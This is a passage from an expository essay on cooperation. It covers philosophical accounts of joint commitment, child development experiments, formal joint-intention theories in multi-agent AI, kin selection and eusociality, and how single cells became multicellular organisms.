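The reply explains why Sue can release Jack from his commitment and a passer-by can't. But a promise would explain that too, and many philosophers find it implausible that a person can never leave a shared walk without her partner's permission. These philosophers could keep Gilbert's idea that partners are committed to each other but drop the requirement for permission. A walker could then stop because her knee hurts without asking, though her partner could still expect to hear why.

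### Tuomela's all-or-none goals

Tuomela later moved away from the account that Searle criticised. Under his collectivity condition, a group's goal is met for one member exactly when it is met for all, and this must hold because the members have accepted the goal as the group's. Two climbers who each want to stand on a summit have separate goals, since one can get there while the other turns back. If they have accepted the goal of their party reaching the summit, the first to arrive has not yet achieved it.

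The second half of the condition separates Searle's versions. With or without the pact, if humanity is better off, every graduate's goal is met. But without the pact, this is true only because of the kind of result they want, since no group has adopted the goal. In his later work, Tuomela adds that members who act in the full group sense, which he calls the we-mode, also act for a reason that belongs to the group.

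Members of rival parties can work together to pass a bill even though each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable, which is a problem for this last requirement. Tuomela can answer that not all cooperation is in the we-mode, because he also recognises a weaker kind among people who act for private reasons. But the requirement then applies only to close-knit groups and excludes much of what parliaments and firms do.

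### Keeping a pact with someone you expect to break it

A commitment is hard to tell apart from a shared expectation as long as everyone expects everyone else to act. Ludwig separates them with an example in which two partners in crime agree never to confess. The police catch them and put them in the usual prisoner's dilemma, in which one who confesses alone goes free. Under questioning, each comes to think the other will probably confess, but keeps to the cover story anyway and accepts what may follow. Ludwig's intuition is that they have frustrated the police together, although neither believed the other was doing his part.

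A thief who keeps the pact even though he expects his partner to confess is willing to make a sacrifice for the agreement. A team reasoner of Sugden's kind would not do this. But silence alone doesn't prove that a thief feels bound, because one who cared enough about his partner's sentence would stay silent even without a pact.

Salomone-Sehr argues in *Cooperation* that people can cooperate without a shared intention. A worker on an assembly line may cooperate with her colleagues and her boss without caring about the firm's profits or knowing what her part is for. She need not have a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense either, since she didn't create her role and isn't motivated by the firm's goals. He also argues that two people can share an intention when one is coercing or exploiting the other, and that we wouldn't call this cooperation.

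The assembly line is a good counterexample to the claim that all cooperation needs shared intentions, but it has little bearing on cooperation for a shared purpose, because the worker presumably turns up for her wages. The point about coercion matters more here, because if Gilbert is right that coerced partners are bound too, a joint commitment can bind people to a purpose that some of them never wanted.

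### What children do when a partner stops

Developmental psychologists have tried to find out when children begin to treat a joint activity as binding. In *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* (Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, 2006), an adult did two practical tasks and played two social games with children aged 18 to 24 months and with three young chimpanzees, stopping at a set point in each. Every child communicated with the adult at least once to try to get him to start again. None of the chimpanzees did, and they took no interest in the social games.

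The paper suggests that the children may have been trying to restore a shared goal. But a child who only wants the toy to work again also has a reason to call the adult back, so the result doesn't show that she thinks he owes her anything. The chimpanzee results are also weak evidence about the species, because they come from only three animals working with a human partner.

*Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009) tested more directly what difference an agreement makes. In the first study, an adult either agreed with the child to play together or joined in uninvited, and later stopped playing. The 24 three-year-olds reacted more often if there had been an agreement, for instance by waiting for her or trying to bring her back. The 24 two-year-olds reacted much the same in both conditions. In the second study, the researchers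 tempted the child away instead. Thirty three-year-olds and thirty four-year-olds more often acknowledged leaving, by looking at the adult or handing her the toy, if they had agreed to play together.

Both studies kept the activity the same and varied the agreement, as Searle did with his graduates. The second is especially informative because the child gets nothing for taking leave. But she does leave, so she treats the commitment as something she may drop if she acknowledges it. This fits the weaker version of Gilbert's idea better than the strict one.

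Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals*, tested whether children keep working with a partner after getting their own reward. Forty-eight children, aged two and a half or three and a half, worked an apparatus in pairs, and one child in each pair got her reward early. Her partner could get his only if she kept working without a further reward. The older children readily did so, but the younger ones did not, although a second study confirmed that children of that age understood how the apparatus worked. The older children helped less readily when they had not first collaborated with the other child.

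So by about three and a half, a child's effort in a joint task doesn't depend only on her own reward, and general helpfulness doesn't fully explain that effort. Working side by side may have created a sense of obligation, made the children like each other more, or made an unequal result seem unfair. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Only the 2009 studies varied whether there was an agreement, and neither tested whether an agreement would keep a child working once she had her own reward.

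### Two cars on the way home

Building cooperating machines requires a definition of commitment that a program can follow. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) develops one from an example with two drivers, here called Ada and Ben. Ada leads and Ben follows until he knows his way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this.

Ada then realises that she doesn't know where Ben lives. She can no longer intend to lead him there, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding away. Or Ben recognises a street, which meets his goal, and he pulls over to enjoy the view without considering what Ada will think.

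The convoy can also break up when neither of these things happens. If Ada makes an odd turn, Ben may wrongly conclude that she has given up, and if Ben stops with engine trouble, Ada may wrongly conclude that he knows the way. Ben may not dare to pull over at all, because he may not know that Ada would stop for him. Both drivers have the right goal and good intentions, but each has to guess what the other's movements mean.

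A single agent such as Ben has a *persistent goal* p if he believes p is not yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting it until he believes it is true or never will be. If he holds the goal for some further reason q, he can also drop it when he believes q no longer holds.

Replacing "believe" with "mutually believe" throughout the definition isn't enough to extend it to two people, because one of them may learn something privately. When Ada discovers that she can't lead Ben home, she drops the goal, so the two no longer mutually have it. But the definition requires them to keep it until they mutually believe it to be impossible. By that definition, they never had a joint commitment, and the same would be true of any pair in which one partner found out first.

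Levesque and colleagues therefore ask less of each partner. An agent has p as a *weak goal* in any of three cases:

- she doesn't believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true;
- she believes that p is true, and wants this to become mutual belief;
- she believes that p will never be true, and wants this to become mutual belief.

Two agents x and y then have a *joint persistent goal* p, held for the reason q, when

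MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ UNTIL [MB(p) ∨ MB(never p) ∨ MB(¬q)] WMG(p).

MB means that x and y mutually believe the bracketed statement. MG means they mutually believe that both want p, and WMG means they mutually believe that both have the weak goal. In words, x and y mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it. From then on, they mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

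### What the drivers now have to do

Ben can no longer just turn off when he recognises his street. He replaces his goal of getting home by convoy with the goal that he and Ada both know he has found the way, and he keeps that goal until they do. He might flash his lights to let her know. Ada has to tell him if she finds she is lost. If Ben's car disappears from her mirror and he hasn't signalled, she can't assume he is home, so she keeps guiding him.

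The definition treats a loss of purpose differently. Suppose they are driving to Ben's house only for a party, and Ada hears on the phone that Ben's family has cancelled it. The list of weak goals doesn't cover this case, so the definition doesn't directly give her the goal of telling Ben. But her commitment lasts until they mutually believe that the reason for the trip is gone, so if she wants to stop leading him, she has to make sure he knows.

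Each driver may do more than necessary. Ada, for example, goes on leading even if she suspects that Ben is about to tell her to stop. Levesque and colleagues argue that this is still rational because she can count on Ben to tell her if her effort is pointless, and because no joint project would survive if both quit at the first doubt. They compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

They also define a joint *intention* as a joint commitment by partners to carry out an action while mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. This explains why partners say things like "ready" and "uh-huh", which maintain the mutual belief. It also means that neither partner is unconditionally committed to their own part. If two people agree to lift a piano together and one hurts her back, the other no longer has to lift his end.

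The definition differs from Gilbert's in how it treats someone who abandons the goal. Suppose Ben loses interest, drives off and doesn't care whether Ada ever finds out. His weak goal has ended too early, so by the definition he and Ada never had a joint persistent goal. Gilbert would say that Ben broke a commitment and that Ada may rebuke him. The formal theory can't describe a committed agent who defects. That is reasonable for a programmer who can decide how her agents behave, but it makes the theory a poor model of people.

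Ludwig's thieves don't fit the formal account either, because they suspect each other and still keep their pact. On that account, suspicion at any level, even the belief that your partner thinks you are suspicious, rules out a joint commitment. Levesque and colleagues conclude that states that distrust each other have no joint commitment to their treaties, and they expect those treaties to fail under strain. The disagreement is about whether a commitment consists in what the partners believe about each other or in what they have undertaken. If it consists in what they have undertaken, distrust makes the commitment harder to keep but doesn't cancel it.

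The theory also assumes that the partners can always reach the mutual belief it calls for, which is a strong assumption for agents who communicate over an unreliable channel. If Ben can't be sure that Ada saw his lights, he needs a reply. Ada then needs to know that he saw the reply, and so on, so no finite number of messages is enough. Working systems therefore have to rely on something weaker than mutual belief.

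### From definitions to working teams

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus also wanted computers to work in teams with people. In their theory of SharedPlans, the members commit to the joint activity while each may know only part of how to carry it out, so Ada and Ben could set off before choosing a route. The group can also contract out a step. Ben could, for example, pay someone at a petrol station to draw them a map. The theory has the features that Bratman requires of shared cooperative activity, and it covers how partners divide up the work in more detail than the account of joint persistent goals, which specifies when they may stop.

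Nicholas Jennings applied joint intentions in *Controlling Cooperative Problem Solving in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems Using Joint Intentions* (1995). He built agents that helped to manage an electricity transport network, with rules for what had to be in place before they started a joint task and what to do if it ran into trouble. An agent that found a joint plan no longer worth pursuing had to tell the others as well as stop its own work. Jennings reported that agents with these rules wasted less effort on tasks that had already failed than agents without them.

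Milind Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) presented STEAM, which combined joint intentions with a hierarchy much like a partial SharedPlan. He used it for two teams of simulated military helicopters and a team of simulated footballers. He could reuse the teamwork rules in each setting because they were separate from the rules of flying or football. Members also kept track of one another, and the team could reassign a lost member's role.

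Before sending a message, an agent in STEAM weighed the loss from sending it against the chance that its teammates didn't already know and the harm that would follow. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the others are unaware, and their ignorance would lose the team 50 points, a message is worth sending only if sending it loses the team less than 5. Tambe's agents therefore communicated less than the strict theory would require.

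These systems are evidence that explicit commitments help agents stay coordinated when they see different parts of a situation. They provide little evidence about whether commitments help agents resist temptation. Jennings and Tambe programmed every agent on a team to pursue the team's goal, so none stood to gain by deserting it.

### Binding yourself

Researchers in cooperative AI, who study how artificial agents with different interests can reach good outcomes, often use "commitment" in a different sense. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) discusses an agent's ability to make its promises and threats credible. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) considers what becomes possible when agents are programs that can read each other's code.

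In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose each player submits a program to play for her. One possible program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, her opponent's program defects and she gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This works even if both players are completely selfish. The programs remove the need for trust, but each player still helps on condition that the other helps, which is exchange.

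An agent can also bind itself without anyone else's consent. Clara, the farmer on the rise, could leave money with a notary and forfeit it if she fails to bring her sandbags. Her neighbours might then rely on her, but they could not release her. She could also use this ability to extort money from them, by binding herself to stay at home unless they paid her. A joint commitment can be made only with the other party's consent, and it gives that party the power to release her.

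Some recent work on agents built from language models doesn't take the joint view. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess (2026) applies his Promise Theory to these agents. The theory grew out of his 1990s software for managing data centres, and its basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. One agent promises to offer something and another promises to accept it. Influence passes between them only if both keep their promises, and only as far as the offer and the acceptance overlap.

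In these terms, Ada promises to lead and Ben promises to follow her. If Ben is also supposed to signal when he knows the way, he has to promise that separately, and Ada has to accept the promise. They have no joint commitment to the convoy. This helps in practice when the agents have different owners, because nobody has to assume mutual belief or a common goal.

It also moves responsibility to the agent receiving a promise. Burgess holds that this agent has the last word on the outcome and should have arranged an alternative in case the provider let it down. In Gilbert's example, Sue can rebuke Jack for walking off, but on Burgess's principle, Ben should have brought a map. Burgess leaves moral blame to human judgement and law. Levesque and colleagues derive the duty to report failure from the joint goal itself, but in Burgess's scheme, an agent that finds its task impossible has to say so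 only if it has promised to.

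## How can natural selection favour sacrifice for a group?

A honeybee that dies stinging an intruder has made no promise to the hive, and we have no reason to think that she reasons about what "we" should do. Biologists explain her behaviour by asking how a gene that leaves its carriers with fewer offspring could still become more common. Darwin noticed this problem in the sterile workers of ant colonies, which have no offspring to inherit their traits. He answered that their fertile relatives can pass the traits on, just as a gardener who has cooked his best vegetable can sow seed from the same stock. Sacrifice here means altruism in the biologists' sense, which is measured by its effects on lifetime numbers of offspring.

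### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, W. D. Hamilton turned this answer into a rule. Selection favours a social act when

rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring the actor loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the actor's genes. Suppose a fifth of a population carries some gene. A carrier's full sister has an even chance of inheriting the same copy, and if she doesn't, she still has a one-in-five chance of carrying the gene anyway. Her total chance is 0.6, which is halfway from 0.2 to certainty, so r is 1/2. For a first cousin r is 1/8, for a random stranger it is 0 and for a clone it is 1.

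If an act leaves the actor with two fewer offspring, selection favours it when a sister gains more than four, a cousin more than sixteen or a clone more than two. Between clones, selection therefore favours any act that raises their combined number of offspring, whichever of them has fewer as a result.

### How selfish will the members of a group be?

The biologist Steven Frank applied the same reasoning to a group that shares a resource. Let y, between 0 and 1, be how selfishly a member competes for it, and let ȳ be the group's average. The member's fitness is

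w = (y/ȳ)(1 − ȳ).

The first factor is a member's share compared with the average member's, and the second is how much the group produces despite the competition. If all ten members of a group compete at a level of 0.5, each gets 0.5. If one of them moves to 0.6, that member gets about 0.58 and each of the others gets 0.48. But if all ten move to 0.6, each gets only 0.4.

To find the stable level, suppose a gene makes its carriers slightly more selfish. For each unit of extra selfishness, a carrier gains (1 − ȳ)/ȳ from its larger share. But its group's average also rises by r, because the carrier belongs to the group and its relatives there tend to carry the gene too. Each unit of rise in the average costs the carrier y/ȳ². When everyone starts at the same level y, the net effect is

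(1 − y)/y − r/y = (1 − r − y)/y.

This is positive when y is below 1 − r and negative when y is above it, so selfishness settles at y = 1 − r.

In this model, r is an individual's relatedness to its whole group, including itself. *The evolution of manipulative cheating* states that in a group of n, r is 1/n plus (n − 1)/n times the individual's relatedness to the other members.

| Group of ten | Relatedness to the others | Relatedness to the whole group | Stable selfishness | Fitness of each member |
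|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Full sisters | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Clones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Even full sisters lose 45% of what they could have had, and selfishness disappears only when relatedness (r) is 1. In groups with lower relatedness, policing can reduce selfishness by reducing its benefits.

### Losing in every group and gaining overall

In an example with two groups of ten, each member has 1 offspring, plus 0.2 for every cooperator in its group, minus 0.5 if it cooperates. A cooperator's contribution adds 0.2 to its own total, so cooperating leaves it with 0.3 fewer offspring.

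| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and defectors | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 10 and 10 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.1 | 0.9 | – |
| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 | – |
| Cooperators' total offspring | 16.8 | 1.8 | 18.6 |
| Defectors' total offspring | 5.2 | 11.2 | 16.4 |
| Cooperators' share before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Cooperators' share after | 76% | 14% | 53% |

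Cooperators lose ground in both groups but gain ground overall, because the group with more cooperators has 22 offspring and the other has 13.

*Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) defines group selection using a formula by George Price, which divides this change into two parts. If every member had its group's average number of offspring, the cooperators' share would rise by 7.7 percentage points. The defectors' advantage within each group reduces that rise by 4.6 points, to 3.1.

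Hamilton's rule gives the same result without comparing the groups' output, because group selection and kin selection are two ways of adding up the same births. The average cooperator lives in a group that is 68% cooperators and the average defector in one that is 32% cooperators, so relatedness to the whole group is 0.36. A cooperator gives 0.2 to each of ten members, itself included, so b is 2, while c is 0.5. Then rb is 0.72, which exceeds c by 0.22. Multiplying 0.22 by the variance of the trait (0.25) and dividing by the average number of offspring (1.75) gives a rise of 3.1 percentage points in the share of cooperators.

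Cooperators will keep gaining only if the next generation's groups also differ in this way. If the offspring formed groups of ten at random, r would fall to 0.1 and rb to 0.2, and cooperators would decline. Families keep carriers of the same genes together, and other processes can too. For example, carriers might recognise each other by a visible mark, which biologists call a greenbeard.

### The dispute over Hamilton's rule

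Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010), in *The evolution of eusociality*, rejected this approach as a general theory. Eusocial animals, such as ants, live in colonies where some members give up some or all of their own reproduction to raise the young of others. They argue that calculations based on relatedness work only in the narrow case where selection is weak, animals affect each other in pairs, and the effects simply add up. If it takes five ants to drag a caterpillar home, adding a second ant achieves nothing, while adding a fifth gets the caterpillar home, so no fixed number b describes what a helper contributes. Where the calculation does work, it gives the same answer as ordinary population genetics, so Nowak and colleagues consider it unnecessary.

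Defenders of the rule answer that b and c can be statistical averages for a whole population. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that in this form the rule covers every case of natural selection, even those where r is zero. But an average b changes as helpers become more common, so biologists have to measure it again. The general rule therefore describes current selection but doesn't by itself predict what will happen later. The same review accepts that biologists can reasonably disagree about how much such a general rule explains.

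Nowak and colleagues also complained that nobody had measured every quantity in the formula for a real case. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) later used long-term records of wild birds to estimate the costs and benefits of helping, and found that birds that feed other parents' chicks are less likely to survive. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, the rule correctly predicted when simulated robots would evolve altruism, even though their genes interacted in ways that the original rule assumes do not occur. But the costs and benefits of the robots' actions could simply be added together, so the test doesn't cover cases like the caterpillar.

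The two sides also disagree about how eusociality began. Nowak and colleagues argue that it arose because a nest was worth defending, and that relatedness was a consequence, since a colony that grows by keeping its young at home will be a family.

### Did the first workers have full siblings?

In the earlier example, a sister gained offspring, who are only half as closely related to the actor as the actor's own offspring would be. A worker instead raises her mother's young. Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, points out that if the mother mates for life with one male, the worker's relatedness to siblings and to offspring both average 1/2. Any lasting advantage in raising siblings, however small, is then enough to favour helping. If two males father equal shares of the brood, average relatedness to siblings falls to 3/8, and a worker must raise more than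 four siblings for every three offspring she gives up for selection to favour helping.

In ants, bees and wasps, full sisters have a relatedness of 3/4, because their father has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to each daughter. Biologists no longer think that this explains why so many of these species are eusocial. A worker's relatedness to her brothers is only 1/4, so her average relatedness to a brood with equal numbers of sisters and brothers is still 1/2. Termites and some shrimps and mole rats are also eusocial, although they lack this genetic system.

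If relatedness helped to cause eusociality, single mating should have come first or arisen with it. Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, tested this with mating records for 267 species of eusocial ants, bees and wasps. They placed the records on a family tree to infer how the ancestors had mated. Single mating was the most likely ancestral state in all eight independent origins of eusociality they could examine. They were least certain about a group of wasps, for which they estimated about a 4% chance of a different ancestral state.

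In some living species, such as honeybees, queens mate with many males. Hughes and colleagues found that in all the species with more than two effective mates (a count adjusted for fathers' unequal shares of the brood), workers had lost the ability to mate and become breeders. Queens seem to have started mating with many males only after their workers could no longer leave to breed.

The data can't show whether single mating came before eusociality or arose at the same time. The study also lacks a comparison group. E. O. Wilson told Scientific American, in *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, that it left out many lineages that never became eusocial. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* adds that if most ancestral species mated singly anyway, the ancestors of eusocial species would usually have done so too, even if single mating did nothing to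 help eusociality evolve. This objection is weaker against the finding about workers, which compares species that are already eusocial. Wilson offered other reasons for queens to mate with many males, and multiple mating does make honeybee colonies more resistant to disease. But that benefit alone doesn't explain why heavy multiple mating is missing from species whose workers can still become breeders.

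Modellers also disagree about the effect of monogamy. *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation* (Nonacs, 2011) reports simulations in which helping often spread faster when females mated with several males, because a varied brood was more likely to include at least one helper. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* (Davies and Gardner, 2018) revisits another model, which had found no consistent effect of monogamy. It allows genes to make workers partly sterile, instead of only fully sterile or fully fertile, and concludes that monogamy does promote sterility.

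*Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* offers a way to reconcile some of these results. In its model, eusociality can evolve when females mate two or three times if colonies grow fast enough. At the growth rate measured in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, it could evolve only if females mate once. A larger gain from helping makes up for lower relatedness, so a good nest and close relatives can both be causes of eusociality.

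### Ant pupae that call for their own destruction

*Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies* (Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues, 2025) examines a sacrifice by the young of the invasive garden ant. When a fungus fatally infects a worker pupa, adult workers open its cocoon, bite it and disinfect it, which kills both the pupa and the fungus before the infection can spread. The adults recognise infected pupae by chemicals on their surface. The researchers wanted to know whether pupae produce these chemicals to call the workers or only as a side effect of illness.

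Researchers infected some ant pupae and gave others a sham treatment, then kept each one either alone or with two adult workers. Ants rub chemicals onto each other, so the researchers first fed the adults sugar containing a heavier form of carbon, which let them subtract whatever the adults had left on a pupa. In 323 worker pupae, levels of two surface chemicals rose only when the pupa was infected and adults were present. Immune genes became more active in infected pupae with or without adults, so an immune reaction alone can't explain the rise in these chemicals.

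The researchers then coated healthy pupae with extracts from signalling or non-signalling pupae. Adults opened more cocoons when the extract came from signalling pupae, although the difference was only just statistically significant for worker pupae (one-sided p = 0.0496) and clearer for queen pupae (p = 0.0145).

Infected queen pupae did not signal, even after receiving about ten times as many fungal spores. They brought their infections under control. The amount of fungus fell almost threefold from its peak, while in worker pupae it kept rising. This suggests that the queen pupae were not cheating, even though a future queen has more offspring to lose. The study does not show what a queen pupa would do if it could not control its infection.

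These results fit Hamilton's rule, because a sterile worker that is about to die loses almost nothing by dying sooner. For the same reason, the results provide little evidence of how large a sacrifice selection can favour. The experiment also didn't vary relatedness, so it doesn't show how closely related nestmates must be for signalling to evolve.

### When does a group have adaptations of its own?

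Dawson and colleagues compare the pupae to infected cells that alert a body's immune system, and call the colony a superorganism. Gardner and Grafen explain when that word is justified. They treat the group as if it were an agent choosing its traits to maximise its own reproduction, then look for six links between this picture and what natural selection does. For example, no new gene should be able to spread if every group is already doing as well as it can, but at least one should be able to if all groups fall equally short.

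All six links hold when the members of each group are clones. Four hold when members differ genetically but have the same expected number of offspring. In such groups, an improvement might need two rare genes in the same group, but their carriers may never meet. When members differ genetically and compete, none of the links is guaranteed.

Groups A and B fall into this last class. Selection between them favoured cooperation, but a prediction based only on the groups' success would have been a rise of 7.7 points, when the actual rise was 3.1. By this standard, a trait can spread because it helps groups outcompete others without being an adaptation of the group. A sterile caste doesn't prove that a colony is a superorganism either, because even sterile workers can be in conflict over the colony's ratio of males to females.

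Some supporters of group selection, including David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober, treat group adaptation as a matter of degree and count any response to selection between groups. On that view, Gardner and Grafen's standard is too strict because no real group is completely free of internal selection. Gardner and Grafen answer that bodies aren't free of it either. Some genes distort inheritance and end up in more than half of an animal's eggs or sperm, but biologists still describe eyes and wings as adaptations of the animal. Gardner and Grafen would therefore accept a colony in which internal selection is negligible, and they suggest honeybees as a candidate because workers police one another.

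*Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* re-examines the six links and distinguishes two ways of understanding them. Price's formula also has a known weakness. If one group happens to contain more animals with good eyesight, the formula counts this as selection between groups, even though no animal's eyesight helps another. Contextual analysis avoids this by measuring how much the group's make-up affects an individual's fitness once the individual's own trait is accounted for. For eyesight, the group effect is zero. For groups A and B, the group effect is 2 and the individual effect is −0.5, which correspond to b and c in Hamilton's rule. The original theory of group adaptation assumed that all members of a group belonged to one class. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) extends it to colonies with permanent castes.

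### What selection does to preferences

Unlike pupae, people often act on preferences. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, ask which preferences would survive if people met in pairs, couldn't see each other's preferences, and reproduced according to their payoffs.

Write π(x, y) for the payoff from doing x when the other person does y. Suppose a few newcomers do y in a population where everyone else does x. If newcomers meet their own kind with probability σ, their average payoff is

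(1 − σ)π(y, x) + σπ(y, y).

σ is 1/2 for siblings who each take their preferences from one parent at random, and 0 when people meet entirely at random. Residents whose preferences lead them to maximise this expression already do what would be best for a newcomer, so a newcomer who acts differently can't beat them.

Alger and Weibull call a person with such preferences *Homo moralis*. Her utility is

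(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x),

where κ is her degree of morality. The first part is what she actually gets, and the second is what she would get if the other person did the same as she does. Their main result is that selection favours a κ equal to σ.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 to her and defecting is worth 5 − 4κ. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1. If she must choose one or the other outright and κ is at least 1/2, she is willing to cooperate whatever she expects the other player to do. If she can also choose at random, she never cooperates when κ is below 1/4, cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ) when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperates when it is higher. At κ = 1/2, the level for siblings, that probability is 2/3.

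One quarter is also the weight a player must put on the other's payoff to start cooperating with a defector, and two-thirds is the weight needed to start cooperating with a cooperator. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main result and a way to repair it. It also shows that if players may randomise in equilibrium, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. Selection on behaviour may therefore not settle which of the two motives people have.

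The motives differ, because *Homo moralis* considers only her own payoffs, real and hypothetical. This is enough to solve Hi-Lo, where she chooses High if κ is above 1/2, whatever she expects the other player to do. She can also look loyal to a group. Alger and Weibull predict some morality towards fellow members and none towards outsiders if people can see who belongs to which group and new values start within one group. But she treats fellow members differently because they are more likely to share her values, and she need not care how any of them fares.

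Her indifference affects her choice when people have to do different things. Suppose the dyke needs one person at each end, and a neighbour is certain to go to the north end. Bram, who reasons for the team, goes south, as would a selfish farmer who wanted the dyke to hold. A *Homo moralis* with κ = 1 tosses a coin, because she considers only what would happen if both of them followed her rule. If both always went south, nobody would be at the north end.

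## How did single cells become organisms whose cells die for the whole?

Many cells in an animal's body die although nothing has attacked them. In programmed cell death, a cell uses its own machinery to take itself apart, and its neighbours usually clear away the remains. The best-known kind is apoptosis. A developing nematode worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, makes 1,090 body cells, and 131 of them die this way, nearly always the same ones. The hand of a human embryo begins paddle-shaped, and the fingers separate when the cells between them die. A protein called p53 can also trigger programmed death in a cell whose DNA is too badly damaged to repair. This stops the cell from passing on the faults and helps protect the body against cancer.

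Hamilton's rule easily explains these deaths in a body that already exists. Apart from new mutations, the cells are clones, so their relatedness, r, is 1. A cell between an embryo's fingers would never have become an egg or a sperm, so it gives up almost no reproduction by dying. But its distant single-celled ancestors could each found a line of their own by dividing. It is harder to explain how cells lost that independence.

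### From a group to a new individual

In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that life became more complex through a few major transitions. In many of these, units that had reproduced on their own joined together and could afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) counts a group as a new individual if its members can no longer reproduce outside it and conflict among them is negligible. Animals, plants and honeybee colonies meet both conditions, while slime moulds and human societies meet neither.

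Cells must first gain something by grouping. A clump may be too big for a predator to swallow, or its cells may make better use of the substances they release. Fisher (2015), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, found evidence that predators encourage the single-celled alga *Chlorella vulgaris* to form groups.

A group of similar cells can then evolve a division of labour. Richard Michod has modelled this by treating a group's fitness as its survival multiplied by its reproduction, since a group that does only one of these leaves no descendants. Suppose two cells each have one unit of effort to divide between swimming, which keeps the group alive, and reproducing. Suppose also that an effort of e at either task yields e², so doubling the effort quadruples the result. If both cells split their effort evenly, each adds 0.25 to swimming and 0.25 to reproduction, so both totals are 0.5 and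 the pair's fitness is 0.25. If one cell only swims and the other only reproduces, both totals are 1 and so is the pair's fitness.

If an effort of e yields √e instead, two specialists still have a fitness of 1, but two generalists have a fitness of 2. Selection therefore favours specialists when each extra unit of effort at a task yields more than the last, as West and colleagues also argue. Since cells of the same kind can't specialise in this way until they live in groups, the benefits of specialising don't explain why the first groups formed.

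Specialisation also helps explain why cells lose their independence. Alone, the swimming cell and the reproducing cell each have a fitness of 1 × 0, or zero, so each has descendants only through the pair. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* describes this as fitness "exported" to the larger unit. A mutation in one cell then spreads or disappears mostly because of its effect on the group. Biologists know less about why cells permanently lose particular abilities, and West and colleagues found almost no research on the question.

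Altruism alone doesn't make a group into an organism. Some bacteria burst and die, releasing substances that harm their competitors, but the surviving cells in their group can still live and divide alone.

### How a survival gene could produce sterile cells

The green alga *Volvox carteri* is a ball of about 2,000 small cells and up to 16 large ones. The large cells produce young colonies. The small cells keep the ball afloat by beating their flagella, but they never divide, and they die once the young colonies have left.

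In *Volvox*, a gene called *regA* keeps the small cells sterile. If a mutation disables it, they begin as swimmers but then grow, lose their flagella and reproduce. *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled relative, has a similar gene that becomes active when light is scarce. A cell in the dark can't make enough food to grow, so it does better to stop growing and stay alive until the light returns. Aurora Nedelcu and Michod proposed in 2006 that *regA* evolved from a gene of this kind. In *Volvox*, *regA* is active in the small cells regardless of how much light there is, so they never grow large enough to divide.

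The gene's effect on growth may therefore have changed very little, even though its effect on reproduction is now completely different. A solitary cell that stops growing can reproduce later, but a small *Volvox* cell never does, and the large cells, which are its clones, benefit. This evidence comes from comparing living species, and the *Chlamydomonas* gene is a relative of *regA*, not its ancestor. Still, the comparison shows how evolution could produce a sterile worker cell without a new gene for sacrifice.

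### Partners that share a fate but not their genes

The biologist David Queller calls transitions among relatives fraternal and those among unlike partners egalitarian. *Volvox* arose through a fraternal transition. The best-known egalitarian transition produced mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells. They descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell, so relatedness between the partners can't explain why they cooperate.

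A mitochondrion and its host cell have a common interest because the mitochondrion normally cannot move to another host, so its line continues only if the cell survives and divides. West and colleagues point out that relatedness among the mitochondria still matters. If a cell contained several strains, one that copied itself faster but harmed the cell could displace the others before the harm became serious. When all the mitochondria are clones, none can gain this way.

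The common interest is also incomplete. Animals and plants usually inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, so males usually do not pass theirs on. In some plants, mitochondrial genes prevent the plant from making pollen, which can benefit the mitochondria if the plant then makes more seeds.

Bacteria that can change hosts gain less from cooperating. Rhizobia, for example, live in the roots of peas and beans and supply the plants with nitrogen, but they reach new plants through the soil. The plants give more resources to strains that supply more nitrogen, so the partnership depends partly on enforcement.

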